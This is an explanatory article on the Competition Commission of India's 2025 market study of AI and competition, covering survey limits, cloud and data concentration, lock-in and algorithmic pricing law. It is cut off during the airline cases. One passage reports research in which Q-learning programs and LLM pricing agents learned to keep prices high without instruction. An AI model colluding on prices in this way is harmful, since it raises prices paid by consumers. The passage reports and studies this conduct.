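# The Competition Commission of India's 2025 market study on artificial intelligence and competition

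## What is the study, and how was it done?

The *Market Study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition* is a report on India's artificial intelligence (AI) industry that the Competition Commission of India (CCI) published on 6 October 2025. The Management Development Institute (MDI), a business school in Gurgaon, carried out the research. The report covers the supply of data, computing power and models in India, the use of AI in other industries, and how competition could suffer. Much of its evidence comes from two surveys, one of Indian firms that build AI (the startup survey) and one of firms in other industries that use it (the user survey).

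### The CCI and the Competition Act

The CCI is the public authority that enforces the Competition Act, 2002. Section 3 of the Act prohibits anti-competitive agreements, such as a pact between rivals to charge the same price. Section 4 allows a firm to be dominant but prohibits it from abusing that position, for example by shutting out rivals or exploiting customers. Sections 5 and 6 cover mergers and acquisitions. Firms must notify the CCI of deals above certain thresholds, and the CCI can approve a deal, approve it with changes or block it. The Act applies to all industries and technologies and has no separate chapter for AI.

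The test for mergers and most agreements is whether they cause or are likely to cause an "appreciable adverse effect on competition" in India. If the CCI finds a violation, it can fine the firm, order it to stop, or order changes to an agreement. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled in Schott Glass that in dominance cases, too, the CCI must analyse the effects of the firm's conduct and bring credible economic evidence of harm.

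The CCI's ordinary work in 2025 included ordering three liquor trade associations in Maharashtra to stop prescribing uniform margins and discounts. It accepted a settlement from Google, which had required makers of smart televisions to install YouTube if they wanted Google's app store. It also cleared Torrent Pharmaceuticals' purchase of J.B. Chemicals on conditions that included the sale of a blood-pressure drug.

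### Origin and legal standing

Besides enforcing the Act, the CCI has a mandate for advocacy, which means explaining the law to firms and officials and advising the government. This work includes market studies, in which a competition authority researches a market to understand it, without accusing any firm. Earlier CCI studies dealt with e-commerce (2020) and medical imaging equipment (2021). The CCI called the AI study a "knowledge building exercise" in its launch announcement, which TaxGuru's *CCI Launches Market Study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition* reproduces.

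The CCI invited bids for the research on 22 April 2024, with a deadline of 3 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Market Study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition in India*. It announced on 13 September 2024 that it had chosen MDI, according to Rediff's *CCI Selects MDI for AI Market Study*. Earlier that year, the CCI's chairperson, Ravneet Kaur, had said that AI could drive efficiency and innovation but also raised concerns about market concentration and anti-competitive behaviour. The study appeared almost thirteen months after MDI's selection. MDI does not date its fieldwork, but it almost certainly collected the survey answers during those months.

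The Competition Commission of India (CCI) said in its press release, which appears in TaxGuru's *Competition Commission of India Releases Market Study Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the methods served an "in-depth and holistic understanding" of the subject. The disclaimer at the front of the report is much more cautious. In it, the CCI describes the contents as general information about broad trends and views, and says the report is not a legal document for use in proceedings. The CCI "assumes no responsibility or legal liability" for the accuracy or completeness of the data or for inferences from them. It also assumes that the information respondents supplied was not incorrect or misleading.

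The report is therefore not a finding against any company, even where it names one as a market leader. The CCI can use it to decide where to look, what to teach firms and what to recommend to the government. If the CCI suspects a particular firm, it has to examine that firm's conduct in a separate case under the Act.

The study aims to describe the AI industry and its essential inputs, identify emerging competition problems, examine uses of AI (particularly in retail, e-commerce, logistics and marketing), and map the relevant law in India and abroad. The first of its six chapters is an introduction. Chapter 2 describes the "AI stack", the layers of AI supply from data and computing power up to the applications people use. Firms in the upstream layers make general inputs such as chips, cloud services and foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others adapt for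 their own products. Firms in the downstream layers adapt those inputs for particular uses and sell the result. Chapter 3 covers the industries that use AI, chapter 4 competition problems, chapter 5 the law and chapter 6 an action plan. An annex offers firms a voluntary template for checking their own AI systems.

### How MDI gathered its evidence

MDI began with published literature, market data from the commercial providers Statista, Market Research Future and Tracxn, and material from Nasscom, the trade association of India's software industry. It then compiled a database of stakeholders and gathered their views through structured surveys, focus groups and semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares topics but lets the conversation develop. MDI transcribed the interviews and asked stakeholders to comment on its findings before finalizing them.

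The commercial databases disagree about the size of the Indian AI market. Statista put it at $6.05 billion in 2024, and Market Research Future put it at $7.63 billion. Their forecasts differ much more. Statista forecasts $31.94 billion in 2031, and Market Research Future forecasts $131.31 billion in 2032. At Statista's implied growth rate, its forecast for 2032 would be about $40 billion, less than a third of Market Research Future's. MDI reports both sets of figures without explaining the gap, which could come from different definitions of the market as well as different expectations.

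For the surveys and interviews, MDI counts 106 respondents:

| Group | Respondents |
|---|---|
| AI developers (laboratories, technology firms, startups, independent developers, researchers) | 50 |
| Suppliers of data, hardware, computing power or cloud services | 5 |
| AI development platforms | 5 |
| Firms that use AI | 30 |
| Investors | 4 |
| Experts in competition law and policy | 11 |
| Industry associations | 1 |
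| **Total** | **106** |

The table counts established technology firms, laboratories, startups and individual researchers together as 50 developers, so it is unclear how many are startups in the usual sense. The 30 user firms were included as customers or "major deployers" of AI. Firms that had decided against AI or could not afford it do not appear as a group, although chapter 3 discusses the disadvantages they face.

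The survey also left out consumers. In April 2024 the CCI wanted the study to cover how AI-driven recommendations and pricing influence consumer choices, according to Rediff's *CCI to Study AI Impact on Competition*, but the published survey results on consumer behaviour come from the user firms. For example, 79% of these firms reported more customer interaction because of AI.

The respondents from the user firms held senior posts in digital marketing, law and policy, product management or technical project management. Their employers included a large IT services company, a bank, a carmaker, a digital payments firm and a maker of graphics software. They were well placed to answer, but several of the employers are large companies, whose experience may differ a good deal from that of a small shop or a regional delivery firm.

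### How many firms stand behind the percentages

The Competition Commission of India does not state how many firms are behind any survey percentage. Readers can work out the numbers from the published figures, because a small group can produce only certain percentages. In a group of 41, for example, each firm accounts for about 2.4 percentage points.

In the startup survey, 88% of respondents said they used machine learning, 78% natural language processing (software that handles human language), 66% generative AI and 27% computer vision. Those shares correspond to 36, 32, 27 and 11 firms out of 41. With ordinary rounding, 41 is the only total up to 50, the size of the whole developer group, that produces all four percentages, and it also produces nearly all the other startup percentages in the text. The percentages in the user survey point to 29 firms, one fewer than the 30 in the table,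 with 22 firms (76%) using machine learning and 14 (48%) using natural language processing.

A few results imply different numbers of respondents. The breakdown of startups by core area of work (67%, 20%, 10% and 3%) matches 30 firms, so the 3% that work on foundation models would be a single company. The answers on access to data suggest about 39 firms, and those on later rounds of funding suggest 38. In the user survey, the 78% that rely on AI from outside suppliers cannot come from 29 firms. The most likely explanation is that some respondents skipped questions. The difference between 41 and 50 may also mean that some developers gave interviews without filling in the questionnaire, but MDI does not explain the difference.

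The startups' most common concern about competition was collusion with the help of AI, at 37%, which would be 15 of 41 firms. Price discrimination came next at 32%, or 13 firms. The sample is so small that the order of these two concerns depends on a difference of two firms.

Suppose that MDI had picked the 41 firms at random from all AI startups in India. Chance alone would still leave a wide margin around the 37%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives the 95% range as

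(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share in the sample (15/41), n is the number of firms (41) and z is 1.96. The result is a range from about 24% to 52%. Over many random samples, ranges calculated this way would contain the true share about 95% of the time. A survey of this size therefore could not tell whether a quarter or half of Indian AI startups worry about collusion. The user survey is less precise still. Its finding that 48% of firms saw substantial efficiency gains (14 of 29) would have a range of about 31% to 66%.

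Even these ranges assume a random sample, and MDI does not describe one. The methodology's section on "Stakeholder Identification and Sampling" only lists the kinds of organisation in the database. It does not explain how MDI chose firms from the database or how many declined to take part, and the report does not reproduce the questionnaire. Startups with a grievance against a large supplier may have been more willing to answer, and firms with good contacts at a business school may have been easier to reach. The size and direction of such biases cannot be estimated from the published material, and a statistical margin of error does not account for them.

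The wording of the results sometimes hides this limit. The executive summary gives the 67% figure for work on applications as a share of "respondent AI startups in India", but chapter 2 gives it as a share of "AI startups in India", as if MDI had measured the whole population.

Chapter 3 makes a more serious mistake about the spread of AI across industries. It reports a "52% adoption rate" for banking and finance, healthcare, IT and manufacturing together, followed by 24% for retail and e-commerce, 14% for marketing and 10% for logistics and delivery. An adoption rate is the share of firms in an industry that use AI. These figures add up to 100%, which adoption rates for different industries have no reason to do. They also correspond exactly to 15, 7, 4 and 3 firms out of 29. The figures seem to be each group's share of the user sample, and they don't show how common AI is in any industry.

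The study was to pay particular attention to retail, e-commerce, logistics and marketing, but those sectors supplied only 14 of the 29 user firms in the survey. Three were in logistics, so any conclusions the report draws about AI in Indian logistics have to rest mainly on literature, company examples and commercial data.

The surveys are useful as a record of perceptions, and the executive summary calls the startup questionnaire a "perception survey". Founders know whether they struggled to find engineers or pay for computing time. If 15 developers think AI could help firms collude, the CCI has a hypothesis worth testing, even if the sample isn't random. But the surveys can't show how often firms in India break competition law. MDI lists algorithmic collusion among "unobservable phenomena" and relied on interviews to explore it, but a respondent who cannot see a rival's pricing software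 can offer only a suspicion. Evidence of a violation has to come from sources such as contracts, internal messages and price records, which firms rarely volunteer. The CCI has made around 16 unannounced raids, according to Wolters Kluwer, and uses them in cartel cases where it fears that firms may tamper with the evidence.

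## How concentrated did it find India's AI markets, and what keeps newcomers out?

The study found that a few large foreign companies lead the supply of data, cloud services and advanced chips in India, and that most Indian startups build applications on top of their products. The startups complained mainly about data, the cost of computing and a shortage of skilled people. The market shares are less reliable than they look, because those for data and cloud services come from one commercial research firm, and the most striking figure, Nvidia's 88% share of graphics processors, measures worldwide shipments of desktop graphics cards.

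### The layers of the AI stack

The bottom layer of the stack is data. Firms in this layer collect, clean and label data, for example by marking the pedestrians in street photographs so that a model can learn to recognise them. Appen, which specialises in training data, leads the Indian market with a 23.4% share, according to the Competition Commission of India. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has 19.2%, Google 15.3%, Microsoft Azure 11.3% and Scale AI 9.4%. Companies such as IBM, Meta, Wipro and Infosys share the remaining 21.4%.

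The next layer supplies computing power, which developers can rent over the internet from cloud providers that run large data centres. AWS led the Indian cloud market in 2024 with 32.6%, followed by Azure with 20.8% and Google Cloud with 11.5%. The other 35.1% went to providers such as Oracle, IBM and Tata Communications. For AI work, data centres need specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. MDI describes high-end AI chips as the "stronghold" of Nvidia, Intel and AMD, and says India's dependence on imported hardware remains a problem. Tata Electronics is building a chip plant in Gujarat with Taiwan's Powerchip, and the first chips were due by the end of 2026.

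The development layer, above computing, is where programmers build models with tools such as Google's TensorFlow and Meta's PyTorch. The next layer is foundation models, for which MDI gives no market shares. It only counts the models, listing 18 from Google, 11 from Meta, 9 from Microsoft and 7 from OpenAI. These counts do not measure use, since OpenAI has the fewest of the four despite ChatGPT's popularity.

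Most of the Indian startups work in the downstream layers, for example on chatbots. In the startup survey, 67% built applications and only 3% developed foundation models. Nasscom estimates that around 80% of India's own large language models are built on existing foundation models. Some Indian firms have their own language models, including Bengaluru's Sarvam AI, which designed its model for Indian languages.

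In the survey, 76% of startups built their products with open-source technology, which anyone can use and modify for free, and 17% relied mostly on proprietary technology. Open-source technology makes entry cheaper, but startups still depend on the largest companies. Google and Meta provide the best-known open-source tools, and startups also need computers powerful enough to run what they build.

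### How concentrated are data and cloud services?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where each s is a firm's share in percent. Squaring gives large firms more weight. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. MDI calculates no such index in its chapters on the AI stack and on competition, but its figures are enough to work out a range.

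For cloud services, the three named leaders contribute

32.6² + 20.8² + 11.5² ≈ 1,063 + 433 + 132 = 1,628.

The other 35.1% adds almost nothing if many small providers share it. If no other provider is larger than Google, it adds at most about 397 points, for a total of about 2,025. This maximum assumes that three providers have 11.5% each and a fourth has the remaining 0.6%.

Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. India's cloud market could be above or below that threshold. The index would be about 1,804 if seven equal providers shared the 35.1%, and about 1,782 if eight did. MDI names eight other providers and indicates that there are more, but gives none of their shares.

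The data layer is less concentrated. Its five named firms contribute about 1,366 points to the index, and the total cannot exceed about 1,550 if no other firm is larger than Scale AI. An index above 1,800 would not prove a violation in either market, because the US agencies use that threshold to assess mergers, along with how much a deal would raise the index, and Indian law allows a firm to be dominant.

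Abhineet Nayyar of IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group, takes a stronger view of the same figures. In an April 2026 article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Nayyar adds up the shares of AWS, Microsoft and Google to get nearly 65% of computing and about 46% of data. The sums are correct, but Nayyar treats three rivals as a bloc and takes the cloud figures as shares of AI computing, although the cloud market includes ordinary storage and web hosting. Nayyar is more convincing in pointing out that the same companies appear in several layers. This overlap matters because a firm that controls one input may be able to steer customers towards its others.

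### Where the market shares come from

The shares for both data and cloud services come from Market Research Future, whose forecasts for India's AI market are far above Statista's. But its 2025 figure for generative AI in India is lower, at $0.36 billion compared with Statista's $1.18 billion. The two firms probably define these markets differently.

Market boundaries are especially unclear in the data layer. Appen sells labelled data made to order, while Microsoft's entry is a collection of public datasets and Google's is a tool for finding datasets. MDI does not say whether the shares measure revenue, customers or something else, and it's hard to see how one measure could cover all three businesses. The list of smaller suppliers includes Kaggle, a data platform that Google owns. If Market Research Future counted Kaggle separately, it understated Google's share.

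MDI presents the 88% figure for Nvidia as a share of the global GPU market and cites a news story from XDA Developers, a technology website. That story reported figures from the consultancy Jon Peddie Research, as Slashdot's *Nvidia Takes 88% of the GPU Market Share* shows. It also put AMD's share at 19%, which is impossible if Nvidia's was 88%. According to the consultancy's original press release, Robert Dow's *Shipments of graphics add-in boards decline in Q1 of 24* (2024), manufacturers shipped 8.7 million graphics cards for desktop computers in the first quarter of 2024, and 88% of them had Nvidia chips. The figure covers only that quarter and only desktop graphics cards, which many people buy for games.

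Nayyar nevertheless gives 88% as Nvidia's share of the GPU market in India. Nvidia may well have a similar share of AI chips in Indian data centres, but worldwide shipments of desktop cards are not evidence of that. The number was also out of date when the CCI published it. Jon Peddie Research had put Nvidia at 92% of the desktop market for the first quarter of 2025, according to APH Networks' *Nvidia extends desktop GPU market share lead beyond 90%*.

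### What startups named as barriers

A market with a few large firms can remain competitive if new firms can enter easily. MDI therefore asked startups what made it hard to compete with established firms, and they could give several answers. The last column of this table converts the percentages into numbers of firms, using a sample size of 41 inferred from the survey results.

| Barrier | Share of startups | Firms out of 41 |
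|---|---|---|
| Quality or quantity of available data | 68% | 28 |
| Cost of cloud services | 61% | 25 |
| Availability of talent | 61% | 25 |
| Cost of computing facilities | 59% | 24 |
| Access to funding | 56% | 23 |
| Cost of data | 39% | 16 |
| Access to computing hardware | 34% | 14 |
| Access to cloud services | 29% | 12 |
| Complexity of the technology | 24% | 10 |
| Vendors' intellectual property | 12% | 5 |

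About twice as many startups complained about the cost of cloud services as about access to them. High prices can result from weak competition or from strong demand for scarce chips, and the survey results are consistent with either.

Although 73% of startups trained models on open data, only 10% said that data was easily available. Most of the application developers wanted more access to closed data, such as financial transactions and medical records. Access is limited partly because large technology companies control some of this data, and partly because hospitals and banks have good reasons to protect their records.

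Shortages of talent and money are even further from the CCI's usual work. Two-thirds of startups said skilled people were not easily available, and another 15% said they were rarely available. Among founders, 83% used in-house funds, 44% had money from angel investors (wealthy individuals who back young companies) and 15% had government support. Half said the next round of funding was not easily available. A startup would have these problems even if ten equal firms shared the cloud market, so they are not in themselves evidence of weak competition.

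A later survey of 308 startups, business users and consumers by The Dialogue, a New Delhi policy think tank, gives more weight to such general problems. According to Rediff's *India's AI Ecosystem* (2026), The Dialogue concluded that the main constraints were a shortage of talent and a lack of data standardisation, rather than market concentration or exclusionary conduct by large technology firms. Standardised data is kept in consistent formats, so developers can combine it without much cleaning. Among AI developers, 63.2% named the lack of standardisation as their biggest data problem and 47.2% named talent as a major barrier, according to the Free Press Journal's *85% Of AI Developers Rely On Public Cloud* (2026). Only 15% found government datasets readily accessible. Neither news report says who funded the survey.

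The Dialogue's results for computing are closer to MDI's than The Dialogue's own conclusion suggests. It found that 74.5% of developers saw enough choice among providers, but that affordability needed continued attention. In MDI's survey, 71% of startups did not name access to cloud services as a barrier, but a majority complained about the cost. The Dialogue probably had a larger sample of developers, since most of its percentages are consistent with a sample of 106. But a developer can be content with a choice of three suppliers in a concentrated market, and opinions about choice don't show whether stronger competition would lower prices.

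### How customers get locked in

Customers who can choose between AI suppliers at the start may also become locked in later, when switching becomes so expensive or difficult that they stay with a supplier they would otherwise leave. This can begin with programming, because a startup that builds its product around one company's model writes its software to suit that model's interface and behaviour. If the supplier changes the model, the startup may have to rewrite the product, and moving to a rival could require similar work. Training a replacement from scratch would be slow and expensive, and the result might reach the market too late to win customers.

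Hardware can have the same effect. Nayyar argues that Nvidia strengthened its position by bundling its GPUs with CUDA, its software platform for programming them. Nvidia's chips become more useful as developers write more software for CUDA, so a rival has to offer both a good chip and a reason to abandon existing software.

Cloud providers can charge "egress fees" for moving data out of their systems, so a customer with a large archive may find it cheaper to stay even if another provider has lower prices. Software licences can also discourage switching, for example if a software maker that runs its own cloud charges customers more to use its programs on a competitor's. The consumer policy group CUTS International covered both issues in two reports in July 2026. According to The Pioneer's *CUTS urges CCI, Govt to probe anti-competitive practices in cloud markets* (2026), CUTS suggested a focused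 CCI investigation of software licensing and a separate market study of cloud services. It also wanted the government or the CCI to encourage cloud companies to extend to India commitments they had made in the United Kingdom, including egress fee waivers and better interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together).

CUTS concluded that existing law could deal with most of the reported concerns, and it opposed new advance rules for cloud companies unless robust evidence from India supported them. The Pioneer does not mention who paid for the research.

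MDI's own interviews gave mixed evidence of lock-in. Startups said that AWS and Microsoft rank partners in "gold" and "platinum" tiers, partly by how much business they bring. Such tiers can reward a startup for concentrating its spending on one supplier. The AI platform companies, which have an interest in the answer, said that their cloud contracts were not exclusive and cited a company that had changed its main provider. That example shows that switching is possible, but not how often customers manage it or what it costs them.

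### Why large firms may keep getting larger

Data can give a leading firm an advantage that grows with use. An online shop with more customers than its rivals has more records of what people buy, so it can train a better recommendation system. The better system attracts more customers, who produce still more records. Economists call this a data network effect. Foundation models may also benefit from an indirect network effect, in which each new application built on a model makes the model more valuable to other users.

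Cloud providers might also gain from their customers' data. MDI warns that data from startups often flows back to the large companies whose infrastructure they use, depending on the agreements between them. This would let a provider learn from firms that compete with its own AI products. But chapter 4 gives no example of a contract that allows this, and its discussion of network effects relies on general reasoning and a 2024 paper by Canada's Competition Bureau.

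In the survey of firms that use AI, 52% said that large companies with more data had a significant advantage in using it, and another 38% saw some advantage. These answers support the idea that data helps incumbents, but they can't establish whether the advantage grows over time or levels off once a firm has enough data.

### Acquisitions and the deal-value threshold

A large firm can also buy a promising rival while the rival is still small. Merger law previously did not cover many of these deals because Indian firms had to notify the CCI only if the businesses involved had large enough assets or turnover. A young AI company may have little of either and still be very valuable for its technology and engineers.

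The Competition (Amendment) Act, 2023 closed part of this gap with a deal-value threshold. Firms must now notify the CCI of a deal worth more than ₹2,000 crore (₹20 billion, or about $238 million) if the target has substantial business operations in India. The CCI can then apply its usual merger test even if the target has little revenue.

Every AI acquisition for which MDI gives a price would have fallen below the threshold. Freshworks paid $230 million for Device42 in 2024, just below it. Gupshup, which makes messaging software for businesses, paid $100 million for the telephone software company Knowlarity in 2022, and 24/7 AI paid $39 million for Voxify in 2012. The new rule therefore covers purchases of expensive startups but leaves out many of the smaller purchases that MDI describes, unless they meet one of the older thresholds.

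These purchases also don't support the fear that global cloud companies are buying up Indian rivals. Amazon is the only one of the three leading cloud firms among the named buyers. In 2021 it bought Perpule, which made checkout software for shops. Many of the other buyers were Indian internet and software companies that wanted a particular tool. Flipkart, for example, bought Liv.ai for its speech recognition. MDI cites no case of a buyer shutting down a competing AI product.

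Partnerships can have similar effects without a full purchase. A cloud company might invest in an AI developer in return for exclusive rights to supply the developer's computing or sell its models, which could deprive rivals of customers or technology. The platform companies told MDI that minority investments are generally good for competition if the AI developer remains independent, but accepted that exclusive rights could cause harm.

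### Evidence that AI makes entry easier

MDI also found signs that AI helps smaller firms compete. In the user survey, 62% said AI had made it significantly or moderately easier to enter their industry. 48% believed AI reduced market concentration moderately, 7% believed it did so significantly, and 28% were unsure.

These firms were describing the industries in which they use AI, such as retail or banking, so their answers don't contradict the concerns about the supply of AI. A small retailer can use a rented chatbot to offer customer service that once needed a large staff, even if only three companies supply the computing behind it. ElasticRun, one of MDI's examples, uses AI to help small grocers keep products in stock and manages orders from more than 200,000 stores. It runs partly on Microsoft Azure, so a service that helps independent shops compete also brings business to a leading cloud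 provider.

Google's response to the study, *Powering India's AI ambition*, emphasises growing access to the main inputs for AI. Google sells several of those inputs and has an obvious interest in this reading. Nayyar draws the opposite conclusion from the small number of startups that work on foundation models. Nayyar's employer, IT for Change, receives money from funders including the Ford Foundation, the European Union and Kotak Mahindra Bank, and the article states that no funder influenced its arguments. The survey result is consistent with both views. High barriers may keep startups out of foundation models, but founders may also prefer applications because they are cheaper to build and quicker to sell.

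### The IndiaAI Mission

The government's main answer to the cost of computing is the IndiaAI Mission, which provides startups with computing power, datasets, training and finance. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) put the mission's budget at ₹10,371 crore (about $1.1 billion) as of October 2026. The mission was still working to expand computing capacity and develop "sovereign" models (those under Indian control). Its platform AI Kosha provides datasets to researchers and businesses, according to Prokerala's *India positioning itself as key player in global AI ecosystem* (2026). This could ease one of the startups' main complaints, although The Dialogue's survey suggests that developers still found most government data hard to use.

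Subsidised computing lowers the barrier only for the firms that receive it. Sarvam, for example, got preferential access to GPUs. By November 2026 it had announced a service to run open-weight models (which anyone can download), including several from China. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that the government has backed selected companies without building the wider industry they need. Sarvam's plan suggests that Indian firms have a growing choice of models, but they still need GPUs to run them.

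## What did it find about pricing algorithms, and can Indian law reach them?

The study describes several ways pricing software could keep prices high, but its chapter on competition gives no Indian example. It relies on survey answers, foreign cases and academic research. Indian law can reach firms that agree to fix prices and then use software to do it, but it probably does not reach software that learns to avoid price competition without any understanding between the firms using it.

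### Four kinds of pricing algorithm

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between people. The Competition Commission of India distinguishes four kinds of software that could lead to it.

Monitoring algorithms collect data on demand and rivals' prices, for example by copying prices from websites. They distort the market only if people have already agreed to collude. The software then helps each firm check that the others are keeping to the agreement.

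Parallel, or hub-and-spoke, algorithms come from a supplier (the "hub") that several competitors (the "spokes") share. Prices can rise even if the competitors have no agreement, because a supplier with many customers in one market has data on all of them and its software could push their prices in the same direction.

According to the study, signalling algorithms use statistical models to respond to market conditions, and they too may produce high prices without an explicit agreement. This description is vague and does not mention a signal. In the wider literature, the term usually refers to software that announces a price rise, checks whether rivals follow and withdraws the increase if they don't.

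Self-learning algorithms use trial and error to find which prices bring the most profit. They may learn that high prices are profitable as long as rivals keep theirs high too, so collusion can arise without anyone agreeing to it or even intending it. Even the programmers may find the results hard to explain.

### What the surveyed firms said

The startups surveyed most often named collusion with the help of AI (37%) and price discrimination (32%) as risks. About 9 firms (22%) named predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive out rivals).

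When asked about pricing practices, 52% of the user firms named dynamic pricing, in which prices change quickly with demand, stock or rivals' prices. Personalised pricing, which bases each customer's price on an estimate of what they would pay, followed at 48%, and targeted pricing at 24%. A single survey can't show growth, though MDI takes the answers as a sign of "growing usage". The firms also seem to have been describing their industries more than themselves, since only 14% of them, or about 4 out of 29, had deployed AI for their own pricing strategies.

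### Can software learn to collude?

Rivals can keep prices high by watching and answering each other, without agreeing to. Economists call this tacit collusion. It works if a firm that undercuts the others expects to lose more later than it gains now. Suppose that a firm earns πC per period while everyone keeps prices high, πD in the one period when it undercuts its rivals, and πN per period once they respond with ordinary competition. If that response is permanent, undercutting does not pay as long as

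δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN),

where δ is the present value of one rupee of profit in the next period. With profits of 10, 16 and 4, for example, δ has to be at least 0.5. Software makes the condition easier to meet. If rivals can answer a price cut within minutes, the periods are very short, so δ is close to 1 and the gain from undercutting is brief.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could learn this behaviour for themselves. In their main experiment, two identical simulated firms chose among 15 prices in each period and remembered only the prices of the period before. Each used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with a value for every possible action in every situation. After each period, the program updates one cell of the table:

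new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here, s is the situation (the last pair of prices), a is the price the program chose, π is the profit it earned, and α sets how quickly it learns. The last term is the value of the best price a′ in the next situation, s′. The program usually picks the price with the highest value but sometimes tries one at random.

The CCI wrongly describes Q-learning as based on deep reinforcement learning. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, while these programs used only a table of 3,375 cells (225 situations times 15 prices). The finding is more striking because the programs were so simple.

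Each unit cost 1 to produce. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. The programs settled on prices between the two, and typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the earlier level. This punishment is important evidence of collusion, because high prices alone could have come from programs that had failed to learn how to compete. Collusion weakened with more firms but remained substantial with three or four.

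The main limitation is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to stabilize. At one price change a day, 300,000 periods would take more than 800 years. But prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it.

The other main study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examined real prices at petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour that suggested its use. Stations with rising margins might also have been more likely to adopt it. To deal with this, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand, which was more likely to depend on decisions at headquarters than on local conditions.

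Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two stations, they rose only if both had adopted the pricing software. In an earlier version of the paper, Assad and colleagues (2020) put the increase at about 9% for stations with competitors and 28% where both stations in a pair had adopted it. The CCI mentions the higher margins but not their size or the conditions under which they rose. Those conditions are the best evidence that the software weakened competition, because if it had simply helped stations predict demand, margins should also have risen at stations with no competitors. However, the researchers inferred adoption from prices and could not see how the software set them.

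### Evidence from language models

Firms can now hand pricing to agents built on large language models, which need no long training in a particular market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) identifies this as a central difference from older Q-learning programs, along with the risk that competitors could exploit those programs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran such agents in simulated markets with few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected prices.

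Those results may not carry over to markets where firms use different systems. Keppo, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that most earlier experiments used identical or nearly identical agents. They ran repeated pricing games with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, and varied features such as the agents' patience. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, reports that they found collusion was less likely with more agents and with more diverse ones.

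The CMA published that review in March 2026, five months after the Indian study. It found no overall consensus in the research. It cited only two field studies, one on German petrol and one on online retail, and neither concerns language models. Language-model collusion is therefore well established only in simulations, and its importance in real markets is unknown. The experiments do undermine the older research's suggestion that software might learn too slowly to matter.

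### The foreign cases

Chapter 4 describes five cases of alleged collusion or price-fixing, all from the United States or Europe. In the best known, David Topkins agreed with other sellers on Amazon to fix the prices of posters, then wrote code to carry out the agreement. The software made the cartel easier to run, but American prosecutors could rely on an ordinary agreement between people.

The European Court of Justice required less in the Eturas case. Eturas, a company that ran an online booking system for travel agencies in Lithuania, sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts. The court held that agencies could be liable for joining a cartel even if they never replied, provided that they knew of the message, did not distance themselves from it and went on using the system.

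People made the important decisions in all the other cases, which involved British poster sellers, Spanish estate agencies whose software blocked listings with fees below 4%, and electronics makers that used software to police retailers' prices.

Shared pricing software is harder to challenge when evidence of an understanding is weak. In August 2025, an American appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had broken the law by using the same revenue management software, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025). A lower court had dismissed the argument that the hotels conspired with each other to follow the software supplier's recommended prices.

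### What counts as an agreement in India

Under the Competition Act, 2002, an agreement includes any "arrangement or understanding or action in concert", even if it is not formal, written or enforceable in court. Section 3(3) presumes that an agreement between competitors harms competition if it directly or indirectly determines prices, and the firms then have to rebut that presumption.

Since May 2023 the same presumption has covered hubs, which are firms in a different trade, such as software suppliers. A hub is presumed to be part of a cartel if it "participates or intends to participate" in furthering it. An earlier draft would have required the hub to participate "actively", according to Wolters Kluwer's *2023 Amendments to Indian Competition Law*. Parliament dropped that word, which made it easier to hold a supplier responsible. But the supplier still has to further an agreement of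 the kind section 3(3) covers, and the amendment contains no rule that competitors agree with each other merely by buying the same software.

The CCI had already considered a hub-and-spoke argument in a ride-hailing case, *Samir Agrawal vs Ani Technologies Pvt. Ltd. & Others* (2018). Agrawal, a lawyer, complained in 2018 that Ola and Uber set fares by algorithm and so prevented their drivers from competing on price. The CCI closed the case without ordering an investigation. It held that a violation of section 3 needs a "meeting of minds". For a hub-and-spoke cartel, the drivers would have had to agree to set prices through the app or to let the app coordinate them, and the CCI saw no sign that they had.

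The CCI regarded drivers who accepted an app's fares as effectively agents of Ola or Uber, which sold riders a single service at a single price. The travel agencies that accepted the cap on discounts, by contrast, were separate businesses that would otherwise have chosen their own discounts. The 2023 amendment would probably not have changed the result for Ola and Uber, because the CCI found no agreement for them to further.

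The Supreme Court of India's *Samir Agrawal versus Competition Commission of India & Ors* (2020) left these findings in place but overruled the appeal tribunal on who may bring a case. It held that anyone can give the CCI information, including someone the conduct has not harmed. This helps outsiders who suspect algorithmic collusion. But the case did not settle whether two companies' algorithms can collude, since Agrawal never accused Ola and Uber of colluding with each other.

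### The airline cases

The CCI looked more closely at pricing software in *Alleged Cartelization in the Airlines Industry* (2021). Its investigators first reported no violation in 2016, and the CCI sent them back to study the airlines' algorithms. They found that four airlines used similar software that sorted seats into price bands and predicted demand. One of IndiGo's programs also gathered rivals' published fares, which makes it a monitoring algorithm in the study's terms.

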